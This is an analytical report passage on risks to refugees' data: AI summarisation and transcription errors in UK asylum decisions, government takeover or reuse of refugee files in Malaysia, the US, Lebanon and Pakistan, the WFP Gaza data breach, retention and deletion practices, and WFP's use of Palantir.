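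Applicants are not told that the Home Office has used AI in their case, and they can't see or correct the summary. The Home Office has not published the prompt for ACS, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* notes that the department has released its data protection impact assessments only in redacted form. A legal opinion for the group concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was likely unlawful, partly because people could not correct wrong summaries of their data. No court appears to have ruled on this.

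Britain's data regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold information about the pilot evaluation in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the regulator is now investigating the ministry's refusal to disclose how staff were trained and how they use the tools, and the borders inspectorate may examine the tools next year.

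The same report says that both tools are based on GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire the model in January. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, a later version. If the Home Office has to switch models, the error rates from the pilot and from live use will not apply to the replacement. The new model may well be better, but only a new test can show whether it is better at summarising asylum interviews.

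### Errors in transcription and translation

ACS starts from a finished transcript. If software also produces the transcript, a mistake can enter before the summary begins. Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Word error rate is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. If a transcript of "I was not arrested in May" leaves out "not", the error rate is one in six, or 17%. Writing "on May" for "in May" gives the same rate, but only the first mistake reverses the applicant's account.

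Suppose a three-hour interview contains 15,000 words and the software gets 5% of them wrong. The transcript would have 750 errors. If one in a hundred of these changed a relevant fact, the transcript would contain seven or eight such errors. An organisation needs to know how often names, dates, numbers and negatives are wrong, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

Transcription software now covers many more of the languages that refugees speak. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that fewer than 10% of characters were wrong in 78% of them. The error rate was higher in the remaining languages, roughly 350, and interviews are often harder to transcribe than test recordings. An interpreter and an applicant may talk over each other, switch languages or use a dialect with few training recordings. UNHCR should therefore test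 its Sorani Kurdish model on recordings of its own interviews.

Transcription software can also add words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on 13,140 short English recordings in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which matters for asylum interviews because someone describing torture may pause often. The 1% figure is out of date because newer systems have replaced the version tested.

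Translation can change an account in ways that an official who can't read the original has no reason to suspect. Rest of World reported in 2023 on an Afghan woman whose US asylum claim failed because her written application didn't match her interview. A translator who worked on the case found that a machine translation had changed "I" to "we" throughout, though each sentence was still good English.

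Applicants and their supporters also use these tools, sometimes because they can't afford a translator. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a British case in which a tribunal had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. A bad machine translation could lead a tribunal to distrust a truthful witness.

Recording interviews can protect applicants. When a caseworker types the interview by hand, an interpreter's mistake usually goes unnoticed because the written record contains only the interpretation. With a recording, a lawyer can have someone listen to the applicant's own words. UNHCR would have to protect the recording as well, since a voice can identify a person even if the transcript has no name.

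### How an invented detail becomes an inconsistency

Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that soldiers came to her house "after the harvest", and the model's summary gives the date as April 2021. Her written statement gives it as September. A caseworker who relies on the summary may conclude that she has given two dates for the most important event in her claim, and the refusal letter may give this as a reason not to believe her.

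She can refute this if she knows where the April date came from. But the refusal letter may say only that she "stated" April, and she has never seen the summary. Her lawyer has to read the whole transcript to prove that she didn't say it. Without a lawyer, she might guess at an explanation, such as that she confused two visits by the soldiers, and so create a real contradiction.

The mistake can also create several apparent inconsistencies when officials compare accounts. Four accounts of the same event make six pairs, and one false date in an otherwise consistent set makes three of those pairs disagree. In a family's file, a false date in the wife's account may also count against her husband, because their accounts no longer match. A country considering the family for resettlement could later compare its own interview with the saved summary and find the "inconsistency" again.

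Invented information about a country can be just as harmful. Betty de G. (2026), in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, reports that the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing a supposed official note that said they could return safely. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. Bot Mutiny recounts a WIRED report that the judge accused the Home Office of citing a document hallucinated by AI. It isn't known whether APS or ACS played any part. Nobody established that the note was missing until the woman appealed, although the caseworker should have been able to check in a few minutes.

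### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

People can find faulty summaries when that is their task. Specialists in the Home Office pilot identified 9% of the summaries as faulty, and these were removed. But reviewers don't always agree on which summaries are faulty. In live use, 26 of the 56 summaries sent for a second check passed.

Much less is known about how often ordinary caseworkers notice errors. Illingworth found that a dedicated inbox for reporting problems with ACS received seven reports in four months. If there were only 7,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, about 1,050 should have prompted a report, so the inbox is a poor way to monitor the tool. The seven reports don't measure how many errors caseworkers missed, because they may have noticed many of them and read the transcript instead.

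The Home Office's regular quality checks wouldn't necessarily find these errors either, because they assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents and don't examine the AI summary itself. A caseworker could consider every document and still remember the wrong date from the summary.

Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved had previously been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that users read the summary instead. This goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the details faster without skipping any. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and none of those interviewed thought it had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and the pilot didn't record which pages they read.

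Caseworkers also have little time to look for errors. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months, so many reviewers have little experience. UNHCR is likely to face similar pressure after losing a third of its staff. In its own research on using AI for information about countries of origin, summarised in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, UNHCR warned that staff might rely on the tools too much.

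Supporters of AI summaries can fairly reply that people make mistakes too. The inspectors found that only 54% of decisions sampled from the year to October 2025, before ACS was in general use, met the Home Office's quality standard. A tired caseworker's notes may be less accurate than a model's summary. The Home Office could test this by having people and the model summarise the same interviews, then asking specialists to mark the summaries without knowing which ones the model wrote.

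The effect on decisions depends on how many faulty summaries caseworkers catch. If 150 of 1,000 summaries are faulty and caseworkers catch 80% of them, 30 could still affect a decision. If they catch half, 75 could. An organisation can measure how many errors its own caseworkers catch by putting known errors into practice files. It can also have an interpreter read the summary back to the applicant before anyone uses it, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice a wrong date or a missing arrest.

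## When governments take over or reuse refugee files

A caseworker's summary stays in the file, and the file may later pass to a government with very different aims from those of the people who wrote it. A host state can use the same list of refugees to issue papers or to find people to deport.

### How a file reaches a government

In joint registration, state officials and agency staff register families together, as in Bangladesh, and both usually have the data afterwards. Under a data-sharing agreement, an agency gives a government selected fields from a register it already keeps. A resettlement referral contains much more, including the family's reasons for fleeing, but covers only people who may move to the receiving country. In a takeover, the state starts registering refugees itself, with or without the agency's files. A government can also demand records, or send police to take them.

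| Route | What the government gets | What the agency still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint registration | A copy, or access to a shared system | Its own copy, and any access it can switch off |
| Data-sharing agreement | The agreed fields | The fields it held back, and later updates |
| Resettlement referral | One family's case in detail | Whether to refer the next family |
| Takeover | New interviews, sometimes the old files | Any old files it has not handed over |
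| Demand or seizure | Whatever staff surrender or police find | Remote access, if staff can cut it in time |

UN archives are legally inviolable, but armed groups can still seize them. In August 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen took over the UN human rights office in Sanaa and seized documents. In a dispute with a member state, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept. When it did so in a dispute with Malaysia over the immunity of a human rights investigator, the court took almost nine months to answer. A similar delay in a dispute over refugee files would give police time to read many of them.

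### What UNHCR's rules require

Paragraph 44 of the General Policy lets UNHCR share personal data under arrangements that give the data "an adequate level of protection". The arrangements must follow the policy's principles, such as necessity and a stated purpose. UNHCR must also give "due consideration" to refugees' rights and to its standards on impact assessments, data breaches and automated decisions, wording that allows it to put other concerns first.

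Paragraph 45 is stricter, but it covers only processors, which must use the data as UNHCR instructs. A labour ministry that receives a list for issuing permits decides for itself how to use the data, so UNHCR can't give it orders. Paragraph 46 doesn't require a written contract, because the arrangements may take the form of an agreement or "other reasonable means".

When UNHCR tells people at registration who will receive their data, it is allowed to name only categories of recipient. The description "government authorities" would probably be enough, although a refugee might feel very differently about data going to the education ministry than to the immigration police. UNHCR's 2015 policy adds conditions for data requests from police and courts, including a link to a serious crime.

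The General Policy has no clause on recalling shared data. What UNHCR can do after sharing depends mainly on whether the government has a copy. If officials only log in to proGres, UNHCR can close their accounts and check which files they opened. If they have a spreadsheet, UNHCR can ask them to delete it, warn the people listed in it and refuse to send updates. Refusing updates has some effect, because addresses and phone numbers soon go out of date, but fingerprints and places of origin don't.

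### Malaysia builds its own register

Malaysia has not signed the 1951 Refugee Convention and treats asylum-seekers as illegal migrants. For decades UNHCR, rather than the government, registered them. It had about 215,600 people on its register at the end of February 2026, more than half of them Rohingya, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks UN agency to temporarily cease registration of refugees* (2026). UNHCR's card gave refugees no legal status, but UNHCR told them that the card might reduce the risk of arrest and deportation, and that it gave limited access to health care and schooling.

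In July 2025 Malaysia's home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, complained to reporters that UNHCR took too long to share its records and that fake UNHCR cards were circulating (Malay Mail, 2025). He added that countries such as the United States were accepting fewer refugees, so more would stay in Malaysia. His ministry had already taken the biometrics of nearly 37,000 people in immigration detention to test its own system. That November his deputy said that letting UNHCR run registration without the government was a security risk, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt to launch refugee registration system on Jan 1* (2025).

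The new scheme, the Refugee Registration Document (DPP, from its Malay name), began on 1 January 2026 in the detention centres. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia New Refugee Registration System Raises Concerns* (2026) describes how it works. MIMOS, a state research company, developed the database. Officials interview each person, and two committees review the findings. Only people the committees confirm as refugees get a card, so the scheme combines registration with a decision on refugee status. The government has not said whether anyone can appeal.

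On 23 July the deputy foreign minister told Parliament that Malaysia had asked UNHCR to temporarily stop registering new refugees. On 18 November UNHCR announced that it had stopped its registration and documentation work, as AsiaOne's *UNHCR halts refugee registration in Malaysia* (2026) reported. The agency said it would continue resettling refugees and helping people in urgent need, and would give technical advice on the changeover.

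The effect on people who already have a UNHCR card is less clear. The refugee group Refugee Action for Change quoted UNHCR as saying only that it was "currently not registering new asylum-seeker cases". If "documentation" also covers renewals, existing cards will gradually expire. The home minister had told Parliament in January that the DPP would be the only document the government recognised.

Neither UNHCR nor the government appears to have announced what will happen to the existing 215,600 records. UNHCR says a proposed roadmap for the transition emphasises "appropriate safeguards", but that could mean handing over everything, a few fields or nothing. UNHCR asked people who registered for details of all their close relatives, anywhere in the world, and for their current home address whenever they renewed a card. A full transfer would therefore give the immigration authorities registered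 people's home addresses, in a country that arrested about 92,000 irregular migrants in 2025.

The two systems already have one link, because before the halt UNHCR asked DPP holders who wanted to register with it to enter their DPP number. For those people, the government's record could be matched with UNHCR's by that number, without fingerprints.

#### Who is left without papers

In October the home minister said that people who entered Malaysia after March 2023 could not get a DPP, according to The Star's *Refugee Registration Document only for those who entered Malaysia before March 2023* (2026). UNHCR's registration is also closed, so someone who fled Myanmar in 2025 and had not yet registered cannot get either document.

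People who arrived earlier may wait years. Aliran's *Refugee protection at risk as Malaysia halts UNHCR registration* reproduced a July statement in which Asylum Access Malaysia, a legal aid group, pointed out that the DPP was still unavailable outside detention centres. The group asked the government to plan the change with UNHCR and keep registration open in the meantime. The chair of a parliamentary committee has since called for the scheme to cover all refugees outside detention by mid-2030. That would require registering roughly 4,800 people a month from October 2026.

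Doctors Without Borders and Asylum Access warned of arrests, forced returns and greater health risks, according to Malaysiakini's *Groups warn UNHCR registration freeze could endanger refugees* (2026). The health risk arises because asylum-seekers without a UNHCR card may have to pay full price for treatment, and may also avoid hospitals for fear of arrest. In Malaysiakini's *UNHCR registration suspension causing fear and uncertainty* (2026), Refugee Action for Change described the card as one of the only ways for asylum-seekers to get subsidised treatment.

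#### What the new card offers

In October the home minister said that people registered under the DPP would get conditional access to jobs, according to Malaysiakini's *Refugees registered under govt programme to get conditional job access* (2026). Refugees in Malaysia have had no right to work, and UNHCR could never grant them one, so this could improve their lives more than any UNHCR card did.

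The card also restricts holders to the state where they registered, unless the immigration director of another state gives them written permission to enter. They can't go to Sabah, Sarawak or Labuan at all. The Home Ministry told Parliament in November that its database would cover identity, "security profiles" and location, according to Malaysiakini's *Home Ministry* (2026). The ministry does not appear to have explained whether officers or software will produce these profiles.

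Refugees would find it hard to challenge a profile because Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 does not apply to the federal or state governments. A 2025 law also allows federal agencies to share data with each other. The government plans to deport about 5,000 detained Myanmar nationals if Myanmar agrees. Myanmar would presumably want to know who they are, so Malaysia might have to give some identity data to the state that many of them fled.

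Malaysia is entitled to know who lives on its territory, and UNHCR has welcomed the DPP as a step towards a national asylum system. But the government's record weakens its case. It introduced an earlier refugee card in 2022, and refugees told Human Rights Watch that officials had pushed them to register by promising work and legal residence. Police continued to arrest and deport cardholders. Until a law sets out what DPP holders are entitled to, refugees have good reason to wonder whether the new promise is any more reliable.

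### Old files reopened in the United States

Malaysia's government wanted refugee files it did not have, while the US government decided to re-examine its detailed files on the refugees it had admitted.

A refugee who hopes to resettle in the United States gives the same account several times. UNHCR or another body refers the case, a support centre working for the State Department prepares it, and an officer from USCIS, the immigration benefits agency, interviews the applicant abroad. Security agencies check names and biometrics. The family agrees to these steps in order to resettle, and the US government owns the completed file.

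On 21 November 2025 the director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), Joseph Edlow, ordered a review of everyone admitted as a refugee between 20 January 2021 and 20 February 2025, about 233,000 people. Staff were to re-interview refugees and could end the status of anyone they found had not qualified. Edlow also suspended decisions on these refugees' green card applications. A refugee who lost status could not appeal to USCIS, but could defend the claim before an immigration judge.

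The first large operation under this policy took place in Minnesota. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, announced Operation PARRIS (Post-Admission Refugee Reverification and Integrity Strengthening) in January 2026. It began with about 5,600 refugees in the state who did not yet have green cards, or 2.4% of the number covered by the November order. Officers were to run new background checks and interview the refugees again about why they had fled.

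Immigration agents also arrested refugees and flew some to detention centres in Texas for questioning. The refugees' lawyers said there were more than 100 arrests. Most of those arrested had entered legally, with the government's approval, and faced no criminal charges.

#### The dispute over detention

US law requires refugees who don't have a green card after a year to "return or be returned to the custody" of Homeland Security for inspection. The government interpreted this as permission to arrest them. The refugees' lawyers argued that "custody" meant attending an appointment, as it had in practice for decades.

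Under the government's reading, refugees could be arrested for lacking a green card even if they had applied for one on time. Refugees can't apply until they have been in the country for a year, so nobody can have a green card when the year ends. The November order then stopped USCIS from approving applications that refugees had filed on time.

On 28 January 2026 Judge John Tunheim, of the federal court in Minnesota, temporarily barred these arrests in the state and ordered the release of refugees already in detention. In February Homeland Security issued a nationwide memo defending its reading of the law. Tunheim rejected that reading on 27 February and replaced his first order with a preliminary injunction, meant to last until he decided the case. The injunction covered only refugees in Minnesota. It limited what the government could do to them during the review, but USCIS could continue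 the re-interviews and the files stayed open.

#### What is known about AI

On 5 December 2025, USCIS announced a new vetting centre in Atlanta and said the centre would use AI. Homeland Security gave the centre a leading role in Operation PARRIS. Some software described as AI will therefore probably process refugee files, but these statements don't show what it does.

No public document appears to show that AI chose the 5,600 cases, compared old interviews with new ones or recommended ending anyone's status. Choosing the cases would not have required AI, since an ordinary database search can list refugees in Minnesota who have no green card. Homeland Security's public inventory of AI tools includes software that looks for copied passages in asylum applications, but those applications, which people file inside the United States, are separate from resettlement files. USCIS has also tested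 a language model that simulates an applicant so new officers can practise interviewing.

An agency might well want to use a language model to compare interviews, but doing so is risky. Someone who described an attack in 2019 and again in 2026 will probably give some details differently, especially through another interpreter. If a tool wrongly flagged 2% of 233,000 honest files, about 4,660 people would come under suspicion. The Privacy Act, the main US law on accessing and correcting federal records, protects only citizens and permanent residents. The refugees without green cards, whom Operation PARRIS targeted first, therefore can't use it to find or correct a mistaken flag.

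#### The government's reasons

Edlow argued that the previous administration had put speed and numbers ahead of careful vetting. Officials also linked Operation PARRIS to large welfare fraud cases in Minnesota, but those cases are not evidence that refugees had lied about persecution years earlier.

An older family-reunification programme provides better evidence of fraud. In 2008 the State Department tested the DNA of African families who had applied to join relatives in the United States. The department could confirm every claimed relationship in fewer than 20% of family groups, and it suspended the programme until 2012. Some of the other families had sold places to strangers or refused the test. Others may have listed an orphaned niece they were raising as a daughter, which misstates the biology but not necessarily the family relationship. The result still shows that household details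 in a refugee file can be badly wrong, and that checking them can be justified.

The security argument gained force on 26 November 2025, when an Afghan man shot two National Guard members in Washington, killing one. He had entered through the 2021 evacuation and later received asylum, so he had not gone through refugee resettlement. USCIS announced the vetting centre nine days after the shooting. In 2022, Homeland Security's inspector general had found that officials lacked some of the information they needed to vet Afghan evacuees. That finding supports rechecking evacuees whose vetting was incomplete, but it is weak support for reopening the files of a Congolese family that had waited years for clearance.

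A narrower review could have started with cases that had specific signs of fraud or a missed check, and let people stay at home while officers investigated. The government would have lost little, because it already knew where most of them lived.

### Lebanon gets a partial list

In 2015 Lebanon told UNHCR to stop registering Syrians, but it later wanted the data UNHCR held. In August 2023 UNHCR agreed to give basic information to General Security, which controls residence permits. Lebanon promised not to use the data for purposes contrary to international law, such as returning someone to persecution.

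UNHCR handed over data that December, but Lebanese officials complained that the dates on which people had entered the country were missing. A Lebanese decision allowed the authorities to deport Syrians who had entered irregularly after 24 April 2019, so the dates would have helped them identify whom they could deport.

Withholding the date did not end deportations. The army was raiding Syrian homes and expelling people in the spring of 2023, before the agreement, and could find crowded buildings without UNHCR's list. There appears to be no public evidence linking a particular deportation to the transferred data, though a refugee stopped at a checkpoint would have no way of knowing whether the data had been used.

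The fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 changed the purpose of the records. In July 2025 Lebanon and UNHCR began a programme of organised returns, under which General Security waived penalties for people who had overstayed. A record of long irregular residence could now help a family leave without a fine. But UNHCR closes the files of people who go home, so a family that flees again may have to prove its case from the beginning.

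### In Pakistan, the expiry date was enough

Pakistan kept its register of Afghan refugees in a state database from the start. The national identity authority, NADRA, began issuing Proof of Registration cards with UNHCR's support in 2007. In 2021, NADRA and UNHCR checked the details of about 1.3 million people and gave them new cards with biometric data.

For years the arrangement helped refugees. The card protected holders from deportation, and from 2019 they could use it to open a bank account. Supporters of data sharing hope for benefits like these.

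The cards expired on 30 June 2025, and Pakistan decided not to renew them. A month later the interior ministry announced that it would start deporting the holders on 1 September, despite UNHCR's objections. Pakistan had already begun expelling Afghans with another kind of card that April. Hundreds of thousands of Afghans left the country during 2025, many after arrests or threats of arrest.

It isn't clear how often police searched the register for addresses. They had little need to, because a card that had once proved its holder's right to stay now identified the holder as an Afghan without that right. The government had changed the meaning of one date, which affected more than a million accurate records at once without any leak or hostile software.

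### Does refusing to share protect refugees?

UNHCR's case for refusing to share information is strongest when a government can't easily collect that information itself. Police can find out that a man is Afghan by asking for his papers, but his UNHCR interview may be their only way to learn that he informed on a militia or that his sister lives in Kandahar. UNHCR can't take the interview back after handing it over.

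Refusing to share a basic list protects refugees less than sharing it would. Malaysia built its own database without waiting for UNHCR's, starting with people in detention, who were least able to refuse. Its ministers then used UNHCR's slowness to justify taking over. Faster sharing might not have saved UNHCR's role, since Malaysia had already tried to introduce its own card in 2022 and wanted more control over where refugees lived. But if an agency refuses every request, the government will probably look for another source.

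Governments reply, correctly, that they can't give papers, school places or work permits to people they don't know about. But schools, employers and planners don't need to know why a family fled. A school needs only a child's name and age, and perhaps the last class completed. An employer needs only the few facts on a work credential, and a planner deciding where to build classrooms needs only totals.

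Even addressing the complaint about forged cards doesn't require a transfer. Malaysian police could check cards at the roadside with UNHCR's free phone app, Verify Plus, which scans the code on a UNHCR card and shows the matching details if the card is genuine. The app wouldn't show how many refugees live in Penang, but UNHCR could publish that number without naming anyone.

Where a ministry does need names, UNHCR could send them one person at a time, when a refugee applies for a permit and asks for the transfer. Someone who fears the authorities could then give up the permit and keep their name from the ministry without losing food or UNHCR's protection. This is slower than sending 215,000 records at once, and a determined government may reject it. Poor families would also still be under pressure to apply. But they would know which ministry was getting their data and what they were getting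 in return. Few of the Rohingya whom Human Rights Watch interviewed in Bangladesh knew this.

Pakistan's register shows why even a fair exchange may not last. It was accurate, UNHCR had helped to build it, and refugees benefited from it for well over a decade. An agency deciding what to share should therefore consider what a hostile successor could do with each field. An employer doesn't need a refugee's home address, list of relatives abroad or date of entry, which would make the refugee much easier to find and deport.

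## Data breaches, retention and dependence on suppliers

Even if an agency refuses to give a government refugees' addresses, intruders can steal them from its database. On 14 May 2026 someone broke into WFP's self-registration app for Gaza, where most people are registered Palestinian refugees. WFP confirmed that the breach exposed data on about 600,000 households. The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026) called it possibly the largest known breach of aid recipients' data. No AI system is known to have been involved.

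### The Gaza breach

WFP describes the app, People Portal, as a replacement for slow in-person registration. People use their phones to apply for food or cash and to update their details when they move. In Gaza this could also be safer, since families didn't have to travel or queue to register. More than 2 million people there had submitted their information.

Goldberg and Loy, who wrote The New Humanitarian's report, took some of the events from WFP's statements and others from an anonymous whistleblower.

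| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An outside expert warns WFP's feedback service about weaknesses in the app | Whistleblower |
| 14 May | WFP's headquarters assures staff that it has fixed the problem | Whistleblower |
| 14 May | Intruders get into the app | WFP |
| 15 or 16 May | WFP detects the intrusion | Whistleblower |
| 31 May | WFP informs recipients through Telegram, a messaging app | WFP |
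| 2 June | WFP confirms the breach to reporters and sends a second message | WFP |
| By 11 August | The portal is open again, before the investigation has ended | Campaigners |

If the whistleblower is right, WFP had two days' warning and wrongly believed it had solved the problem. But the whistleblower didn't know who the expert who reported the weakness was, and WFP said it couldn't answer specific questions about the timeline. The intruders may also have used a different weakness.

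It isn't clear when the app went offline. WFP said it "took immediate action to shut down the platform" but gave no date. According to Goldberg and Loy, both Telegram messages said WFP had paused the app, so the pause must have begun by 31 May. Antoniuk reported in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that WFP announced the suspension on 2 June.

The exposed data included names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and locations, down to the neighbourhood. According to Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a joint statement by digital rights groups and academics, the app also collected dates of birth, marital status, relatives' names and identity numbers, pregnancies and disabilities. Applicants also had to give the date of their latest move and the number of times they had moved since 7 October 2023. WFP has not said publicly whether the intruders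 reached these details.

It also hasn't said how many individuals the breach affected. Access Now thinks the 600,000 households probably represent millions of people. At five people per household, that would be 3 million, more than Gaza's population of roughly 2 million, so some households must be small or appear more than once. But the breach could have exposed nearly everyone who had registered.

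The locations may be the most dangerous data. Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, so it already has most of the names and identity numbers, but it may not know where a displaced family is sheltering. Criminals could use the phone numbers to pose as WFP and ask for money. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack, and there is no public evidence of who did it.

WFP said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. This is weak reassurance, because an army or armed group that used the records to find someone would have no reason to reveal it. Access Now's warning that such data feed military targeting is plausible in Gaza, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used these records that way.

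### Telling people about a breach

WFP told recipients 17 days after the intrusion. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to report it to the regulator. If WFP discovered the intrusion on 15 or 16 May, an NGO covered by the GDPR would have had to report it by 18 or 19 May. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also tell them "without undue delay". No regulator can enforce such deadlines against WFP, because it has immunity.

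Under UNHCR's 2015 policy, if a data breach is likely to injure or harm a refugee, the official in charge should make "best efforts" to inform them without undue delay. The official has to judge how serious the danger is and, because the policy sets no fixed deadline, how much delay is acceptable.

An agency may have good reason to wait a few days before announcing a breach. Disclosing a weakness before fixing it invites more attackers, and a vague early message could frighten people away from food distributions. But WFP says it shut the platform immediately, which would have removed the first reason well before 31 May. The whistleblower said WFP had done no risk assessment by then, so careful study of the danger doesn't easily explain the delay.

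WFP's messages warned people about impostors and suspicious links, and told them their aid would continue without a new registration. This advice is useful against fraud but does little for a family that fears an attack on its shelter, since the family can't change its identity number and may have nowhere else to go. Aaron Martin, a data researcher at the University of Virginia, told Goldberg and Loy that notifying people was a fundamental obligation, but that it was unclear what they could do "besides freak out".

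Access Now and its co-signatories asked for an independent investigation that would state how many people were affected. They also wanted WFP to keep the app closed until it had assessed the risks in Gaza and shown that it had dealt with them. They called for security audits, limits on how long agencies keep data, and evidence that each detail is necessary, and wanted none of this to interrupt aid.

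WFP could justify some details more easily than others. It needs to know roughly where a family is to deliver food there, and a pregnancy may entitle a woman to extra nutrition. A count of every move since October 2023 may help rank families by hardship, but it also records how they have fled. A 2022 audit found that WFP's Palestine office had not assessed or reduced the risks of collecting personal data, because it lacked technical staff. WFP (2023), an internal audit of the risks when partners process data, also raised the issue of privacy impact assessments.

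Tech for Bad, a group that campaigns against aid agencies' ties with technology companies, says in its petition *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026) that the portal had reopened by August, before an independent investigation had ended. Access Now had asked WFP to finish a risk assessment before reopening it, and it isn't clear whether WFP did. But keeping the portal closed would have deprived newly displaced families of an easy way to report where they were.

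### What the Red Cross changed after its breach

A breach at the ICRC exposed data on more than 515,000 people, many of whom were missing, detained or looking for relatives. Intruders entered its servers in November 2021 through a weakness that a software update would have fixed. The ICRC discovered them about 70 days later, after installing better detection software, and announced the breach the next day, 19 January 2022.

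The ICRC was therefore much slower than WFP to find the intruders, if the whistleblower's dates are right, but much faster to tell the public. Reaching the affected people individually took longer. The Red Cross phoned, wrote letters, made public announcements and sent staff to some remote communities.

Before putting the systems back online, the ICRC added two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and stronger tools for detecting attacks. It also hired outside testers to try to break in. These measures make another intrusion harder and may help staff notice one sooner. They don't reduce how much information an intruder could take, which depends on what the organisation collects and how long it keeps it.

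### Why agencies keep files for years

Refugee files often remain useful long after aid ends. A family that went home may have to flee again, and a Rohingya refugee may need a record of their former village to claim a right to return. Old records also help staff find duplicate registrations, answer complaints and show auditors where the money went. If an agency deleted a file soon after refusing someone aid, that person would lose the evidence needed to challenge the refusal.

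The UN's data-protection principles allow agencies to keep personal data only for as long as the stated purposes require. UNHCR's General Policy follows them but makes exceptions for archives and long-term protection. Its 2015 policy goes further and treats every individual case file, open or closed, as a permanent record. Only data outside those files has to be deleted once its purpose ends.

Permanent retention is reasonable for a decision that recognises someone as a refugee, because the person or their children may need it decades later. Keeping an old phone number permanently, or the name of a neighbour who once collected the family's food, is harder to defend. UNHCR could keep a closed file permanently without leaving it in a database that thousands of staff and partners can search.

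The longer an organisation keeps data, the more likely a breach becomes. If the chance of a breach each year is p, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an assumed 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach is about 6% over three years and 33% over twenty. Keeping records longer also increases the number held. A programme that registers 100,000 new people a year and deletes each record after three years will hold 300,000 records. If it deletes nothing, it will hold 2 million after twenty years, and a breach would expose almost seven times as many people.

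WFP's own database, SCOPE, holds records of many people the agency no longer actively serves. Goldberg and Loy cite a 2021 audit that found 63.8 million identities in SCOPE, of which WFP was actively managing about 20 million. A breach then could also have exposed the other 44 million (69%), though the figures are now five years old and some of those people may have been waiting for another round of aid. WFP says the Gaza breach did not affect SCOPE, which it had planned to introduce fully in Palestine in 2026.

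### What remains after deletion

When an officer deletes a file, it disappears from the screen, but other copies may survive.

| Where data may remain | Why the copy exists | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | To restore the database after a failure or attack | The end of the backup period |
| Logs | To show who opened or changed a file | The log's own time limit |
| Search index | To find passages quickly | A separate deletion from the index |
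| Trained model | The file was part of the training data | Usually, retraining without the file |
| Partners' copies | To deliver aid or check eligibility | Deletion by each partner |

If an agency keeps backups for 90 days and deletes a family's file on 1 March, a copy will survive in the backups until about 30 May. If an attack on 1 April forces the agency to restore its February backup, the file will come back. Staff can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted case numbers and deleting those files again after any restoration. The list should contain only the case numbers, because it is a record of people who asked the agency to delete their files.

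Deleting logs early protects refugees, because even after a woman's file is gone, a log of searches may show that someone looked for her. But it also harms them, because investigators need logs to learn what an intruder took. An organisation that kept logs for only 30 days could not have traced the start of an intrusion like the ICRC's, which lasted 70 days.

A search index may contain copied passages as well as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Deleting only the passages isn't enough, because the text can sometimes be reconstructed from the numbers. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University exactly recovered 92% of texts of about 20 to 25 words this way. An asylum-seeker's account of an arrest could fit in a passage of that length.

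A family's records are hardest to delete when a model has been trained on them. A simple formula that predicts household spending keeps only a weight for each input, so removing one family out of thousands would barely change it. But a language model trained on interview notes may have memorised an unusual passage. Deleting the notes would not remove the passage from the model, and neither would a filter that blocks it from the model's answers.

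Retraining the model without the file solves the problem but can be expensive. One way to reduce the cost is to divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. A deletion request would then require retraining only one of the 20 models, though the combined system may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. Researchers have also developed faster "unlearning" methods that adjust an existing model, but it is difficult to prove that these remove every trace of the file. An organisation avoids the problem if its model only reads files during a request and is not trained on them, but it still has to deal with logs and supplier settings.

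### What WFP uses Palantir for

An outside supplier adds another place where data may remain, and sometimes the agency can't easily do without that supplier. WFP's best-known case is Palantir, a US data analytics company whose customers include the US military and immigration authorities. They began with a pilot in 2017, and in 2019 WFP announced a five-year partnership to combine data from across the organisation in Foundry, Palantir's software platform.

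DOTS, a system WFP built on Foundry, combines records that would otherwise be kept in separate databases, so a logistics officer could compare the flour in a warehouse with the trucks available and the amount people need. WFP says this helps staff find information quickly and anticipate problems. According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*, WFP said in 2019 that the pilot had already saved $30 million. That is WFP's own estimate, but better planning can plausibly save a lot of money in an organisation that then moved 3 million tonnes of food a year.

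WFP says DOTS excludes data on individual recipients. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs its food security analysis, told a UN committee that no personal information about them passed through the Palantir software. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* says the data include aggregate information on recipients, and data on partners, suppliers and transporters.

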